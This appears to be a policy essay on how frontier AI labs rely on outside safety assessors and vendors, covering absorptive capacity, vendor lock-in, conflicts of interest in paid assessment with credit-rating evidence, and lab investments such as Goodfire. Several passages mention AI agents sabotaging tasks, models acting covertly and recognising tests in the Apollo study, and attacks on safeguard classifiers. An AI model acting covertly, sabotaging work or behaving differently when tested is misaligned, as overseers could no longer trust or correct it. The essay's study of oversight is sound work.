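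The peak, however, comes when a firm spends 87% of its sales revenue on outsourced research, or 96% if it is among the 1% of firms that do the most internal research. Grimpe and Kaiser acknowledge that firms rarely reach this point. Among the firms that outsourced at all, 90% spent no more than 4% of their sales on it, and 99% spent no more than 38%. With so few firms near the peak, the downward part of the curve is mostly extrapolation, and a quadratic curve fitted to diminishing returns has to turn down somewhere. The finding that internal research makes outsourcing more productive is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the peak. But most firms appear in the data only once, so this finding also comes largely from comparing different firms, and better-run firms may simply be good at both internal research and outsourcing.

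Overall, the evidence makes it fairly likely that internal and outside research work better together, but it doesn't establish how much of this is cause and effect. It gives no usable figure for how much outsourcing is too much. It also concerns commercial success, and a company can count its sales of new products much more easily than a lab can count the accidents it has avoided.

Grimpe and Kaiser's reasons for expecting harm also don't all apply equally to labs. One is that competitors can hire the same contractor, so purchased knowledge gives a firm no advantage. A lab has little reason to mind if its rivals' models become safer too. But they also argue that outsourcing takes up managers' attention and can erode the skills a firm needs to fit outside work into its own, and both could easily happen at a lab.

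### Commissioning, judging and acting

How much expertise a lab needs depends on the kind of outside research it uses. Cohen and Levinthal expect firms to need less research of their own when a supplier has tailored its work to their needs, as contract laboratories tend to do, than when they use university science. A lab should therefore find a custom-built monitor easier to use than an academic paper on how models deceive people, though someone at the lab still has to explain what it needs.

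A lab that commissions a monitor for coding agents, for example, has to know which agents can change important systems, what their logs record, and what behaviour would be alarming. A vendor can suggest possibilities from its work with other customers, but it doesn't know which of the lab's internal tools has unusually broad permissions. Cohen and Levinthal stress that this kind of knowledge is specific to a firm and that people mostly acquire it by working there. They quote a defence of AT&T's decision to keep Bell Labs inside the company, on the grounds that its researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's problems.

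To judge the monitor, the lab needs test cases that the vendor has not seen and an estimate of how many false alarms to expect. Suppose the lab's agents carry out a million tasks in a month and try to sabotage 20 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will produce 18 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If nobody at the lab can tell these apart, the staff will probably make the monitor less sensitive until the number of alarms is manageable, and they won't know how many of the 18 real ones they have lost.

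Acting on the result may mean retraining a model, taking away an agent's permissions or delaying a release. The people who can do these things often don't deal with vendors. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, and warn that a few of them may not be enough. If the training team can't follow what the gatekeeper tells them, they can't use the knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly wide range of staff to outside knowledge when a field is changing quickly and nobody knows where in the firm that knowledge will be useful. A lab that sends every external report to one partnerships manager goes against this advice.

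In the table, the first 5 units of research bring 38 units of usable knowledge, while going from 20 to 40 brings only 33. This pattern follows from the shape of the invented function, so it isn't evidence that a small internal team is the most efficient choice. Grünfeld suggests that an S-shaped curve might be more realistic, in which case the first few units would achieve very little. Cohen and Levinthal also argue that brief exposure to a subject is not enough and that intensity of effort is critical. A lab where two people each spend a day a week on monitoring may therefore get almost nothing from a good vendor.

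### How labs have used outside work

Published cases from 2025 suggest that labs act quickly on outside findings about systems they already understand well. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to take control of that computer. OpenAI reported in September that it fixed the problem within one business day. The testers did the difficult work of finding the flaws, but fixing them that fast required engineers who knew the product thoroughly.

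Anthropic described a more demanding case in the same month. It had let the American centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, attack the classifiers that stop its models from helping with dangerous requests. The testers received versions of the models without safeguards, details of how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores. One attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic had developed the classifiers itself, so its staff could presumably tell whether an attack had exposed a weakness in the design or an isolated mistake. A lab that had licensed the classifiers might have had to ask the vendor.

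In its joint work with Apollo Research on scheming, OpenAI adopted an outside way of measuring a problem. OpenAI trained models to reason about a set of principles against deception before acting, and Apollo helped test whether they still acted covertly, for instance by withholding important information. The rate of covert action for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI already had the training method and people who knew how to use it, so it mainly needed good tests from Apollo and experience in interpreting them. Interpretation mattered because the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall but would not be visible from the headline rates alone.

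All three accounts come wholly or partly from the labs, which have little reason to publicise outside work that they ignored or failed to understand. The accounts show that a lab with strong staff can successfully adopt outside research, but not how often labs with weaker staff fail to do so.

The embedded assessments of 2026 may make adoption easier, since outsiders can ask questions while they work and lab staff can explain what is feasible. Cohen and Levinthal expect more difficulties when one group simply hands its work to another. At OpenAI, where Apollo and Transluce are embedded, the main sign of adoption would be OpenAI's own teams using their methods after the assessors leave.

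### How a lab comes to depend on a vendor

A lab can become dependent on a vendor without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose it licenses a monitor for its AI agents, and the monitor works well. The engineers who had been building an internal version sensibly move to other projects. Two years later, the agents are very different and the vendor has updated its product several times. Nobody at the lab could now build a replacement or tell if the updates had missed a new kind of misbehaviour.

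In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new knowledge from it, however valuable that knowledge becomes. Without expertise, the firm doesn't recognise the signs that it should invest again, and even if it did, catching up would cost more than keeping up would have. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel apply the same reasoning to countries, arguing that those with little ability to absorb new technology may fall further behind as the leaders advance.

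Hiring only partly makes up for missing expertise. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can quickly buy the capacity it needs through recruitment, consultants or takeovers, because newcomers take a long time to learn how the firm works. Frontier labs are better placed than most companies because they employ many machine-learning researchers who already know the models and could move to safety work. Full lockout therefore seems unlikely, but those researchers still wouldn't know which past alarms had been false or why someone had set a threshold where it was.

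A lab that depends on a vendor takes on commercial risks, because the vendor can raise its price, go out of business or sell itself to a rival lab. The bigger risk for safety is probably that the lab will miss whatever the vendor misses. If several labs license the same monitor, they may all miss the same thing at the same time.

A lab's dependence on an outside assessor doesn't necessarily cancel out vendor capture, in which the supplier comes to serve its customer. Dependence makes it harder for the lab to threaten the assessor, but a lab that can't judge the assessor's work can't reward it for being good. It will tend to reward what it can see, such as punctual reports and few false alarms, and the assessor will learn to supply these. Each side then depends on the other, and nobody checks whether the monitoring works.

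A lab can reduce the risk fairly cheaply. It can keep its own set of test cases hidden from the vendor, run a second monitor on a sample of tasks, and have some staff keep trying to get past the main monitor. It should also store its logs in a form that another vendor could use. This work requires people whose main job is to understand the problem, but the lab doesn't need to build a product as good as the vendor's.

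### Shared concepts and independence

A lab learns most easily from outsiders who think as its staff do. Cohen and Levinthal point out that shared language and concepts make communication efficient, but that a group whose members all have the same specialised background may be unable to draw on knowledge from elsewhere. It may even reject ideas because they come from outside, which managers call the "not invented here" syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal's ideal is partial overlap, in which people have enough in common to understand each other but otherwise know different things.

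They were writing mostly about people inside a firm, but the same trade-off applies to an external assessor. Suppose a lab believes that the main danger from its agents is sabotaged code. An assessor who accepts this will design careful tests for sabotaged code, and the lab will find the report clear and easy to act on. If the agents are in fact more likely to cause harm by misleading the staff who supervise them, both the lab and the assessor will miss that danger. This can happen even if the assessor has no financial tie to the lab and reports every result honestly. Rules about fees and shares don't prevent it, and staff who move between labs and assessors can make it worse by carrying the same assumptions with them.

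An assessor probably becomes more like the lab over time. Cohen and Levinthal cite research on project teams which found that the longer people had been in a group, the less they communicated with anyone outside it. Outsiders who spend years embedded in a lab could likewise come to have its staff as their closest colleagues and talk less with people elsewhere.

A lab may not learn more from a long relationship with an assessor. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, used patent citations to track how much companies in alliances learned from each other. Learning rose at first and later declined, and having similar technology increased it only modestly. Patent citations are a crude measure of learning, and companies in an alliance are not assessing each other. But if labs and assessors follow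 the same pattern, a lab could change its assessors every few years, and choose ones with different backgrounds from its own, without learning much less.

An outside assessor that thinks differently from the lab would be harder for the lab to understand, so someone has to translate its arguments into terms the lab can use. If the lab's own team is weak, the assessor has to do this, by adopting the lab's terms and its picture of the risks. A strong internal team can work out for itself what an unfamiliar argument means for the lab's models. A lab that cuts its safety staff because it has hired outsiders therefore makes it harder for those outsiders to think differently from the lab.

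## Paid contracts with firms that assess their customers

When a lab pays its external assessor, the assessor has a financial reason to avoid annoying the lab. Credit rating agencies have long had much the same conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay them to rate those bonds, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. This problem is separate from an assessor coming to share a lab's assumptions, which can happen without payment.

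A paid contract can soften an assessor's report even if the lab never asks for favourable findings. Suppose an assessor finds that a model completes a dangerous task in 3 attempts out of 20. The assessor could truthfully write that the model usually fails or that it sometimes succeeds. The assessor must also decide whether to put the result in the summary or on page 40, and whether 20 attempts are enough to support a conclusion. Staff who know that the contract is coming up for renewal may make the gentler choice each time while sincerely believing that they are being fair. An investigator who later read their emails would find no sign of pressure from the lab and could miss the bias.

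### When softening a report pays

For an assessor that cares only about money, softening a report pays when

*d × V > q × L*

Here *d* is how much an honest report would lower the chance that the lab renews the contract, and *V* is the value of future business with the lab. The chance that someone exposes the softening is *q*, and the assessor's loss if that happens is *L*.

Suppose an honest report would lower an assessor's chance of renewal from 0.9 to 0.5, and the future business is worth $5 million. Softening the report then saves the assessor 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million on average. If being caught would cost the assessor $10 million, softening is financially worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below $2 million / $10 million = 0.2.

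The result also depends on the assessor's other business. Exposure hurts an assessor mainly because its other customers stop trusting it, so a firm with hardly any other customers has less to lose. If the firm also sells the lab consulting or software, a harsh report puts those sales at risk, even if it makes the lab only slightly less likely to keep buying.

| Situation | Expected gain from softening | Expected loss from softening | Does softening pay? |
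|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 × $5m = $2m | 0.1 × $10m = $1m | Yes |
| Exposure is more likely | $2m | 0.3 × $10m = $3m | No |
| Exposure is more likely, but the lab is almost the only customer | $2m | 0.3 × $4m = $1.2m | Yes |
| Exposure is more likely, but the firm also sells the lab $20m of other services | $2m + 0.1 × $20m = $4m | $3m | Yes |

Reliance on one customer may be even worse than the table suggests, because losing that customer could force the firm to close. Having several labs as customers protects the firm less than having customers outside the AI industry, because the labs may all dislike the same things. If a harsh report on one lab reduces the probability that each of three others will hire the assessor by 0.1, and each is worth $5 million to the assessor, the gain from softening the report rises by $1.5 million. That would be enough to make softening profitable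 in the second row of the table.

The numbers are invented, and *d* is not always positive. A lab that wants to find its mistakes, or to persuade sceptics, might prefer an assessor who has been tough before. Most assessors also care about more than money, and many took up the work because AI worries them. But conscience is better at preventing lies than gentle wording, which is easy to justify to oneself and much harder to expose. So if fees do affect assessments, they will probably cause many small shifts and very few outright falsehoods.

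### Evidence from credit ratings

Small shifts are hard to detect in a single report, but credit ratings are a good place to look for them because two agencies often rate the same bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally charged investors for its ratings, then switched to charging bond issuers in July 1974. Its competitor Moody's had switched four years earlier.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to test whether the source of payment mattered. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The change probably came from something at S&P, since a broader cause such as a stronger economy should have raised both agencies' ratings.

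The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring higher fees or those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more reason to want a better rating. This is the study's most persuasive finding, because a general change in S&P's methods would not obviously have affected only those bonds.

In their 2011 summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category. Ratings move in whole steps, so this average could come from one bond in five moving up one category, and an investor looking at a single bond would have noticed nothing odd. The increase lowered the interest rate that issuers paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

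The study doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P might have been too strict before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information, and that the higher ratings reflected this information. It finds that after agencies adopted issuer-pay, they became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies that investors paid. Companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically also tended to be more profitable later.

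The two findings are compatible. An agency could learn more from issuers, and so become more accurate overall, while also favouring the issuers who paid the most. Better information might account for the rise in ratings for weaker companies, which may have had more to explain. It is less clear why better information would raise ratings mainly where fees were high.

The information argument applies quite well to AI. A contracted assessor may see internal models and logs that no outsider could obtain, and a slightly lenient report based on them could be more useful than a candid report based on the public product. But the lab could give an assessor the same access without paying it, as OpenAI does with Transluce, so the argument supports giving assessors access more than it supports paying them.

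### Does reputation keep raters honest?

Defenders of the issuer-pays model usually reply that the need to protect their reputation keeps raters honest. Issuers pay for ratings because investors believe them, so an agency that inflates its ratings destroys the value of its own product. This amounts to claiming that *L* in the condition is very large.

Concern for its reputation did not stop S&P's ratings from rising, though it may have kept the increase small. Such concern also restrains a firm only while the firm cares about the long run. Moody's employees testified after the 2007 financial crisis that the company's culture had changed once it sold shares to the public, and that managers had pushed staff to focus on revenue and market share at the expense of the company's reputation.

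Reputation also depends on feedback about whether past judgements were right. Investors can count how many bonds in each rating category default, so over the years they can tell if an agency is too generous. An AI assessor publishes far fewer judgements, and the most important ones concern rare events. If an assessor calls ten models safe when each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 60% chance that none of them does, and the assessor will then appear to have been right every time. Reputation should work better for claims that others can check soon after release, such as whether a model's safeguards resist a certain kind of attack.

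Comparing assessors could supply some of the missing feedback, as it did for bonds, but their results are currently hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, without technical standards for these evaluations, assessors design and analyse their studies inconsistently. If two assessors reach different conclusions about a model, a reader can't easily tell whether one was lenient or they measured different things.

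Changing who pays doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want such bonds but face rules that make low-rated ones costly to hold, so a generous rating helps them too. The paper is a draft and covers only one agency, but its reasoning applies more widely. A donor who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could also have a preferred answer, and an assessor who depends on that donor might hesitate to report that a risk is small.

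### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Anthropic announced the largest known contract of this kind, with Accenture, on 18 September 2026. Accenture's evaluators will test and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. They will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training and talk to staff directly. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and to report incidents.

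Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026, according to Accenture (2026), and made Faculty's chief executive its own chief technology officer. The company had more than 400 staff. AI Spectrum India reports that Faculty had worked on model safety with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had helped the UK's AI Security Institute with baseline safety assessments.

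Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The combined $2 billion is not a fee, and the announcement doesn't state how much of Anthropic's money will go to Accenture. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the news.

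If Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture evenly over the five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture could therefore survive losing the contract far more easily than a small assessor could. It also has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients. For both reasons, it has less incentive to soften a report than a start-up with one customer does.

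For the unit doing the work, which had about 400 staff when Accenture bought it, $200 million a year would be a huge contract, and its managers' careers may depend on keeping it. Accenture's own investment could also increase its dependence, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Capacity built to evaluate those models has few other buyers, although governments and businesses that use AI might want some of it.

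Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use the programming tool Claude Code, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment. They also planned to sell products together to other businesses, including banks and hospitals.

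As a large customer, Accenture has good reason to want Claude to be safe and can complain without risking much. But it also earns money by persuading clients to adopt Claude, and a report that Claude is dangerous would make this harder. Accenture would lose those sales even if Anthropic accepted the report and renewed the contract. In the condition, the cost of an honest report would then include lost sales to Accenture's clients as well as lost business with Anthropic, and no promise from Anthropic could prevent the lost sales.

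On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab. Accenture plainly doesn't meet this condition. It comes closer to meeting Anthropic's own standard, which rules out financial or operational dependence on the lab. Accenture as a whole doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic financially, but it may depend on Anthropic operationally if tens of thousands of its developers now write software with Claude Code.

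Anthropic has been fairly open about the weakness of the arrangement. It said in the announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the better options, pooled or government funding, are not yet available. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, but having admitted it, the company will find direct payment harder to defend once an alternative exists.

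Anthropic is also working with other assessors, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and METR's team has begun to receive employee-like access. If METR examines some of the same evidence as Accenture and publishes its own conclusions, softening a report becomes riskier for Accenture because METR could notice. This could do more to keep Accenture honest than any clause in its contract, but it won't help in areas that only Accenture examines.

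### OpenAI's terms for paying testers

OpenAI has published more detail about how it pays. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, and some decline it on principle. Payment can be money, credits for using OpenAI's models, or both. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the results.

This last rule is sensible, and the AI Evaluator Forum also asks for it in its open letter. But it covers only the fee for the current assessment. An assessor paid in full for a damaging report may still not get another contract, and the condition depends on the value of future contracts. The Forum goes further and asks for funding that assessors can count on even after they publish unflattering findings. A five-year contract that the lab couldn't cancel because of a bad report would partly provide this, at least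 until the final year.

OpenAI's terms also make the assessor's position harder for readers to judge. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so an assessor under such a contract would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much it earned. OpenAI also reviews and approves publications, and says it does so to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy.

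OpenAI has handled one kind of paid criticism well. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review how it estimated the worst that someone could do with the model. They recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. Readers of such a record can see that the assessors raised objections, and over time they would notice an assessor who never raised any.

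The industry as a whole has written little about assessors' fees. The Frontier Model Forum names independence of judgement as a feature of effective assessments and calls for sustainable ways to fund them. But its general principles for third-party assessments cover rigour, expertise, access and security, and set no conditions on who pays or what else the assessor sells.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

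FrontierMath, an Epoch AI benchmark, illustrates the risk of keeping a funding agreement secret. OpenAI's support for the benchmark stayed hidden until December 2024. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported that the model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. Critics also objected that OpenAI had seen much of the test. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and that its promise not to train on them was only verbal. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

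The secrecy did damage because readers of the o3 announcement could not allow for a connection they didn't know about. It also harmed the mathematicians, who might have refused to take part or asked for more money if they had known they were helping OpenAI. None of this shows that Epoch made the problems easier or that OpenAI trained on them.

Epoch promised to disclose such ties in future. It also began withholding some problems from OpenAI so that it could test models on material the company had not seen. In April 2025 it published its own test of the released version of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and the set of problems had changed. Still, Epoch published an unflattering result about a company that had paid it, which is at least some evidence of independence in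 fact.

Disclosure helps readers decide how closely to check work, but it can't show whether money affected the result. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, a study of credit ratings, Badoer, Demiroglu and James disclose that S&P had retained James as a paid expert in litigation over its ratings, and say this had no effect on their conclusions. Readers have to take the second statement on trust, but they can look more carefully at anything in the paper that favours S&P. Contributors to FrontierMath had no chance to do the same with anything that favoured OpenAI.

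### Assessors that also sell products

Apollo Research assesses OpenAI's models from inside the company and also sells Watcher, a monitoring product. Whether this threatens its independence depends largely on who buys Watcher. If the buyers are mostly banks and software companies that use AI agents, the product makes Apollo less dependent on labs and gives it customers who would be angry to learn that it had softened a report. If OpenAI were a major buyer, Apollo would be in the position shown in the last row of the table and would risk losing sales whenever it published something harsh.

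Under the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, Apollo could sell Watcher to a bank while assessing OpenAI, but could not sell it to OpenAI on any significant scale. Auditors face similar restrictions on selling other services to the clients they audit. The restriction could be expensive for a small organisation, because the labs run more AI agents than almost anyone and are natural customers for a monitor.

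If Apollo sold its monitor, Watcher, to OpenAI, it would also sometimes have to judge its own work, because an assessment of whether OpenAI could catch a misbehaving agent would have to cover the monitors OpenAI uses. The same can happen to a firm that sells no product. The Frontier Model Forum describes some assessors who design tests to add to a lab's own capacity, and others who check whether the lab's testing was sound. A firm that did both for one lab could end up confirming that its own tests were sound.

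Product sales can also lead an assessor to overstate risks. A firm that sells monitors for AI agents benefits when companies believe that agents misbehave, so it has some reason to present a rare failure as a common one. This doesn't remove the pressure to please a lab, since the same firm could exaggerate the danger of AI agents in general while going easy on the lab that pays it.

Assessors need not stop selling products altogether, because sales outside the AI industry may be one of the few sources of income that depend on neither labs nor donors. An assessor that also sells to labs could limit the conflict of interest by publishing a list of those labs and the share of revenue each provides, and by declining to assess any lab that uses its products heavily.

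## Investment in safety-tooling firms and their acquisition

A lab that hires a firm or licenses its software can leave when the contract ends, but a lab that buys shares usually stays tied to the firm until the firm is sold or goes public. Economists use the term "corporate venture capital" for an established company's minority investment in a start-up. Drug and computer companies have made such investments for decades, but frontier labs have little history of making them in safety. Anthropic made its first direct investment in another company in April 2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). It bought a small stake in Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting what happens inside AI models.

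### What a stake gives a lab

Shares entitle a lab to part of what the firm earns or sells for. Investors can also negotiate for regular accounts and business plans, a board seat, or a say over a later sale. Start-ups tend to reserve these rights for their largest investors, so a lab with 1% of the shares may get little more than a financial stake.

The size of a lab's stake isn't a perfect guide to its power over the firm, though. A lab that owns 10% and can veto a sale can stop a rival from buying the firm. Even a right to match other offers could deter rivals, who might not bid if they expected to win only when they had offered too much.

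| Tie | What the lab usually gets | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake, no board seat | A share of any profit | Mostly how it looks |
| Stake with a board seat | Accounts, customers' names, a vote on strategy | What the lab learns about its rivals |
| Large stake without votes | Much of the profit and a close working relationship | Other customers leave |
| Full ownership | The final say over staff, products and publication | Nobody outside the lab is assessing it |

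An investment is safer for independence than a contract in one respect, because a lab can decline to renew a contract after a harsh report but can't take back money it has already invested. However, start-ups often need more money within a year or two, and if an existing investor refuses to put in more, other investors may wonder why. A firm counting on the lab's support in its next round has much the same worry as one waiting for a contract renewal.

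A lab that holds a majority of a firm's votes threatens the firm's independence more than a minority shareholder does, because it can replace the firm's managers rather than only argue with them. A firm that a lab controls may still build excellent tools and be frank with its owner in private. But its assessment of the owner is an internal assessment, and some standards for external assessors bar ownership by labs for this reason.

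### The prospect of being bought

A lab can influence a firm it doesn't own if the firm's shareholders hope the lab will buy it. Suppose a safety-tooling firm is worth $1 billion on its own, but a lab might pay $4 billion for it. If publishing a harsh report about that lab lowers the chance of a sale from 10% to 5%, the report costs the shareholders 0.05 × $3 billion = $150 million on average. In the earlier example, an honest report cost a firm worried about a contract $2 million in expected business.

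These numbers are invented, but sale prices can be so much larger than fees that even a small change in the chance of a sale matters. The people who write the report may also own shares, since start-ups commonly pay staff partly in them. The incentive exists as long as the lab is a plausible buyer, even if it isn't considering an offer.

The prospect of a sale can also give a firm a reason to look hard for problems. A lab that wants to buy a good team might be impressed by one that found a serious flaw in the lab's models, and a rival lab might be even more impressed. The firm has less reason to publish the flaw, because it can impress a possible buyer by reporting it privately. The most likely effect is that the lab hears about problems that the public doesn't.

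Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce have no shares to sell, which largely removes this incentive, although their staff can still take jobs at labs. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* describes Goodfire as a public benefit start-up. Such companies can generally weigh a public purpose alongside shareholder returns, but they can still be acquired.

### Why a start-up would take the money

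A start-up has good reason to be wary of investors in its own line of business. To persuade a lab to invest, the start-up has to explain what it has built, and the lab may have a team that could build the same thing. Arrow's paradox of selling information therefore also applies to selling shares.

Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition*, tested whether this fear of being copied prevents deals. They studied 1,646 start-ups that received venture funding in the 1990s, comparing industries with strong and weak legal protection for inventions. A start-up was less likely to get money from a corporation in its own industry where protection was weak, and more likely to where it was strong. Start-ups therefore often avoided the corporations that could learn most from them, unless the law stopped those corporations from copying their inventions.

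The study has no data on what founders said to possible investors, so the fear of copying is inferred from the pattern of deals. But that pattern reverses between strong and weak legal protection, which supports the inference. If corporations simply preferred start-ups from other industries, stronger protection shouldn't have changed that.

*Swimming with Sharks* (2008), by Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, examined when entrepreneurs accept the risk anyway, using corporate investment in five American technology industries over 25 years. Start-ups took money from potentially dangerous partners when they needed resources that established companies were especially able to provide, such as large amounts of capital or manufacturing. They also did so when they could protect themselves by keeping their technology secret or forming the tie later.

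Safety-tooling firms need things that only labs have. A firm that studies the internals of models can learn a lot from those anyone can download, but it needs a lab's cooperation to examine that lab's best model. It also benefits from talking to the people who trained the model and from a customer that will try its tools on difficult problems. By the logic of *Swimming with Sharks*, such firms should be fairly willing to accept lab money.

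Secrecy and waiting to accept a lab's investment are less attractive defences for safety-tooling firms. A firm that hides its methods from a lab also hides them from independent researchers who might find mistakes. Waiting harms the public less than secrecy does, because a firm that first raises money elsewhere can develop its own methods and customers before any lab has a claim on it.

### Goodfire and its investors

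Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer neural networks to find out which parts do what. Its first platform, Ember, let developers see which components of a model were active as it processed a prompt, and change or disable them. For example, if a model answered a question wrongly, a developer could use Ember to find the components responsible and switch them off (SiliconANGLE, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding*, 2025).

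Goodfire had a tie to Anthropic before Anthropic owned any of it. Part of Goodfire's first funding came from the Anthology Fund, a $100 million start-up fund that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures runs with Anthropic. Menlo provides the money, and Anthropic contributes access to its products and research and $25,000 in credits for its models. MediaPost's *Menlo Ventures Forms $100M AI Fund, Takes Page From 2008 Apple Deal* reports that Anthropic takes no stake in the start-ups. The fund's launch announcement lists "trust and safety tooling" among its five main areas.

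Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation* adds that start-ups in the fund get regular access to Anthropic's team and meet its leaders at demo days. The start-ups don't have to build on Anthropic's Claude models. The credits matter little to a company that goes on to raise millions, so the contact with Anthropic's staff was probably worth more. Anthropic got an early look at promising firms without putting in any money.

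Menlo led a $50 million funding round for Goodfire in April 2025. AIM Research puts Anthropic's contribution at just $1 million, which would have bought 0.5% of the company even at a valuation of only $200 million. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the investment reflected a belief that interpretability was among the best bets for making models understandable and steerable. That seems believable, because Anthropic has a large interpretability team of its own and couldn't expect to make much from $1 million.

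In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names nine investors in the round "and others", and Anthropic isn't one of the nine. The round sold 12% of the company, so a 0.5% stake would have shrunk to about 0.44% if Anthropic bought no more shares. In a $5 billion sale that stake would bring in about $22 million, which is very little compared with Anthropic's budget for its work with Accenture, so Anthropic has no financial need to protect the investment.

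Menlo's stake in Goodfire matters more to Goodfire's independence than Anthropic's $1 million investment does. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, joined Goodfire's board in 2025. Menlo first invested in Anthropic in early 2023 and led a large follow-on round in 2024, so it may well have more money invested in Anthropic than in Goodfire. A Goodfire finding that badly damaged Anthropic could cost Menlo far more than it gained from Goodfire's reputation for candour.

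The people involved had professional ties before the investment. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Another Goodfire researcher, Lee Sharkey, co-founded Apollo Research. Because interpretability is a small field, Goodfire could hardly have hired leading researchers without such ties.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

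OpenAI's leaders approached Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman was among those who spoke to the firm several times. A companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, says the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

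Goodfire declined to sell, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation, so the refusal is decent evidence that the founders care about something besides a quick sale. It is weaker evidence of independence, because founders who expected the company to be worth $10 billion in two years would also have refused, and would still have had a reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers.

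In November Goodfire partnered with OpenAI without being acquired, as one of four organisations in the first phase of OpenAI's embedded assessments. Goodfire's researchers are to use the company's platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience and expects them to use the findings to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

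Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but says this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because debugging a training run for the people running it is closer to supplying a tool than to delivering a judgement. OpenAI also has good reason to want frank results. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents all four organisations as there to "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards. A reader could easily conclude that Goodfire is checking OpenAI on the public's behalf, when its main job is to help OpenAI's engineers.

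Goodfire could also end up judging its own work, as Apollo would if OpenAI bought its monitor. Goodfire wants its platform to shape models during training as well as inspect them, and says it has used interpretability this way to halve a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements). If OpenAI trained a model with Goodfire's methods, Goodfire would be a poor choice to assess for outsiders whether the training had worked.

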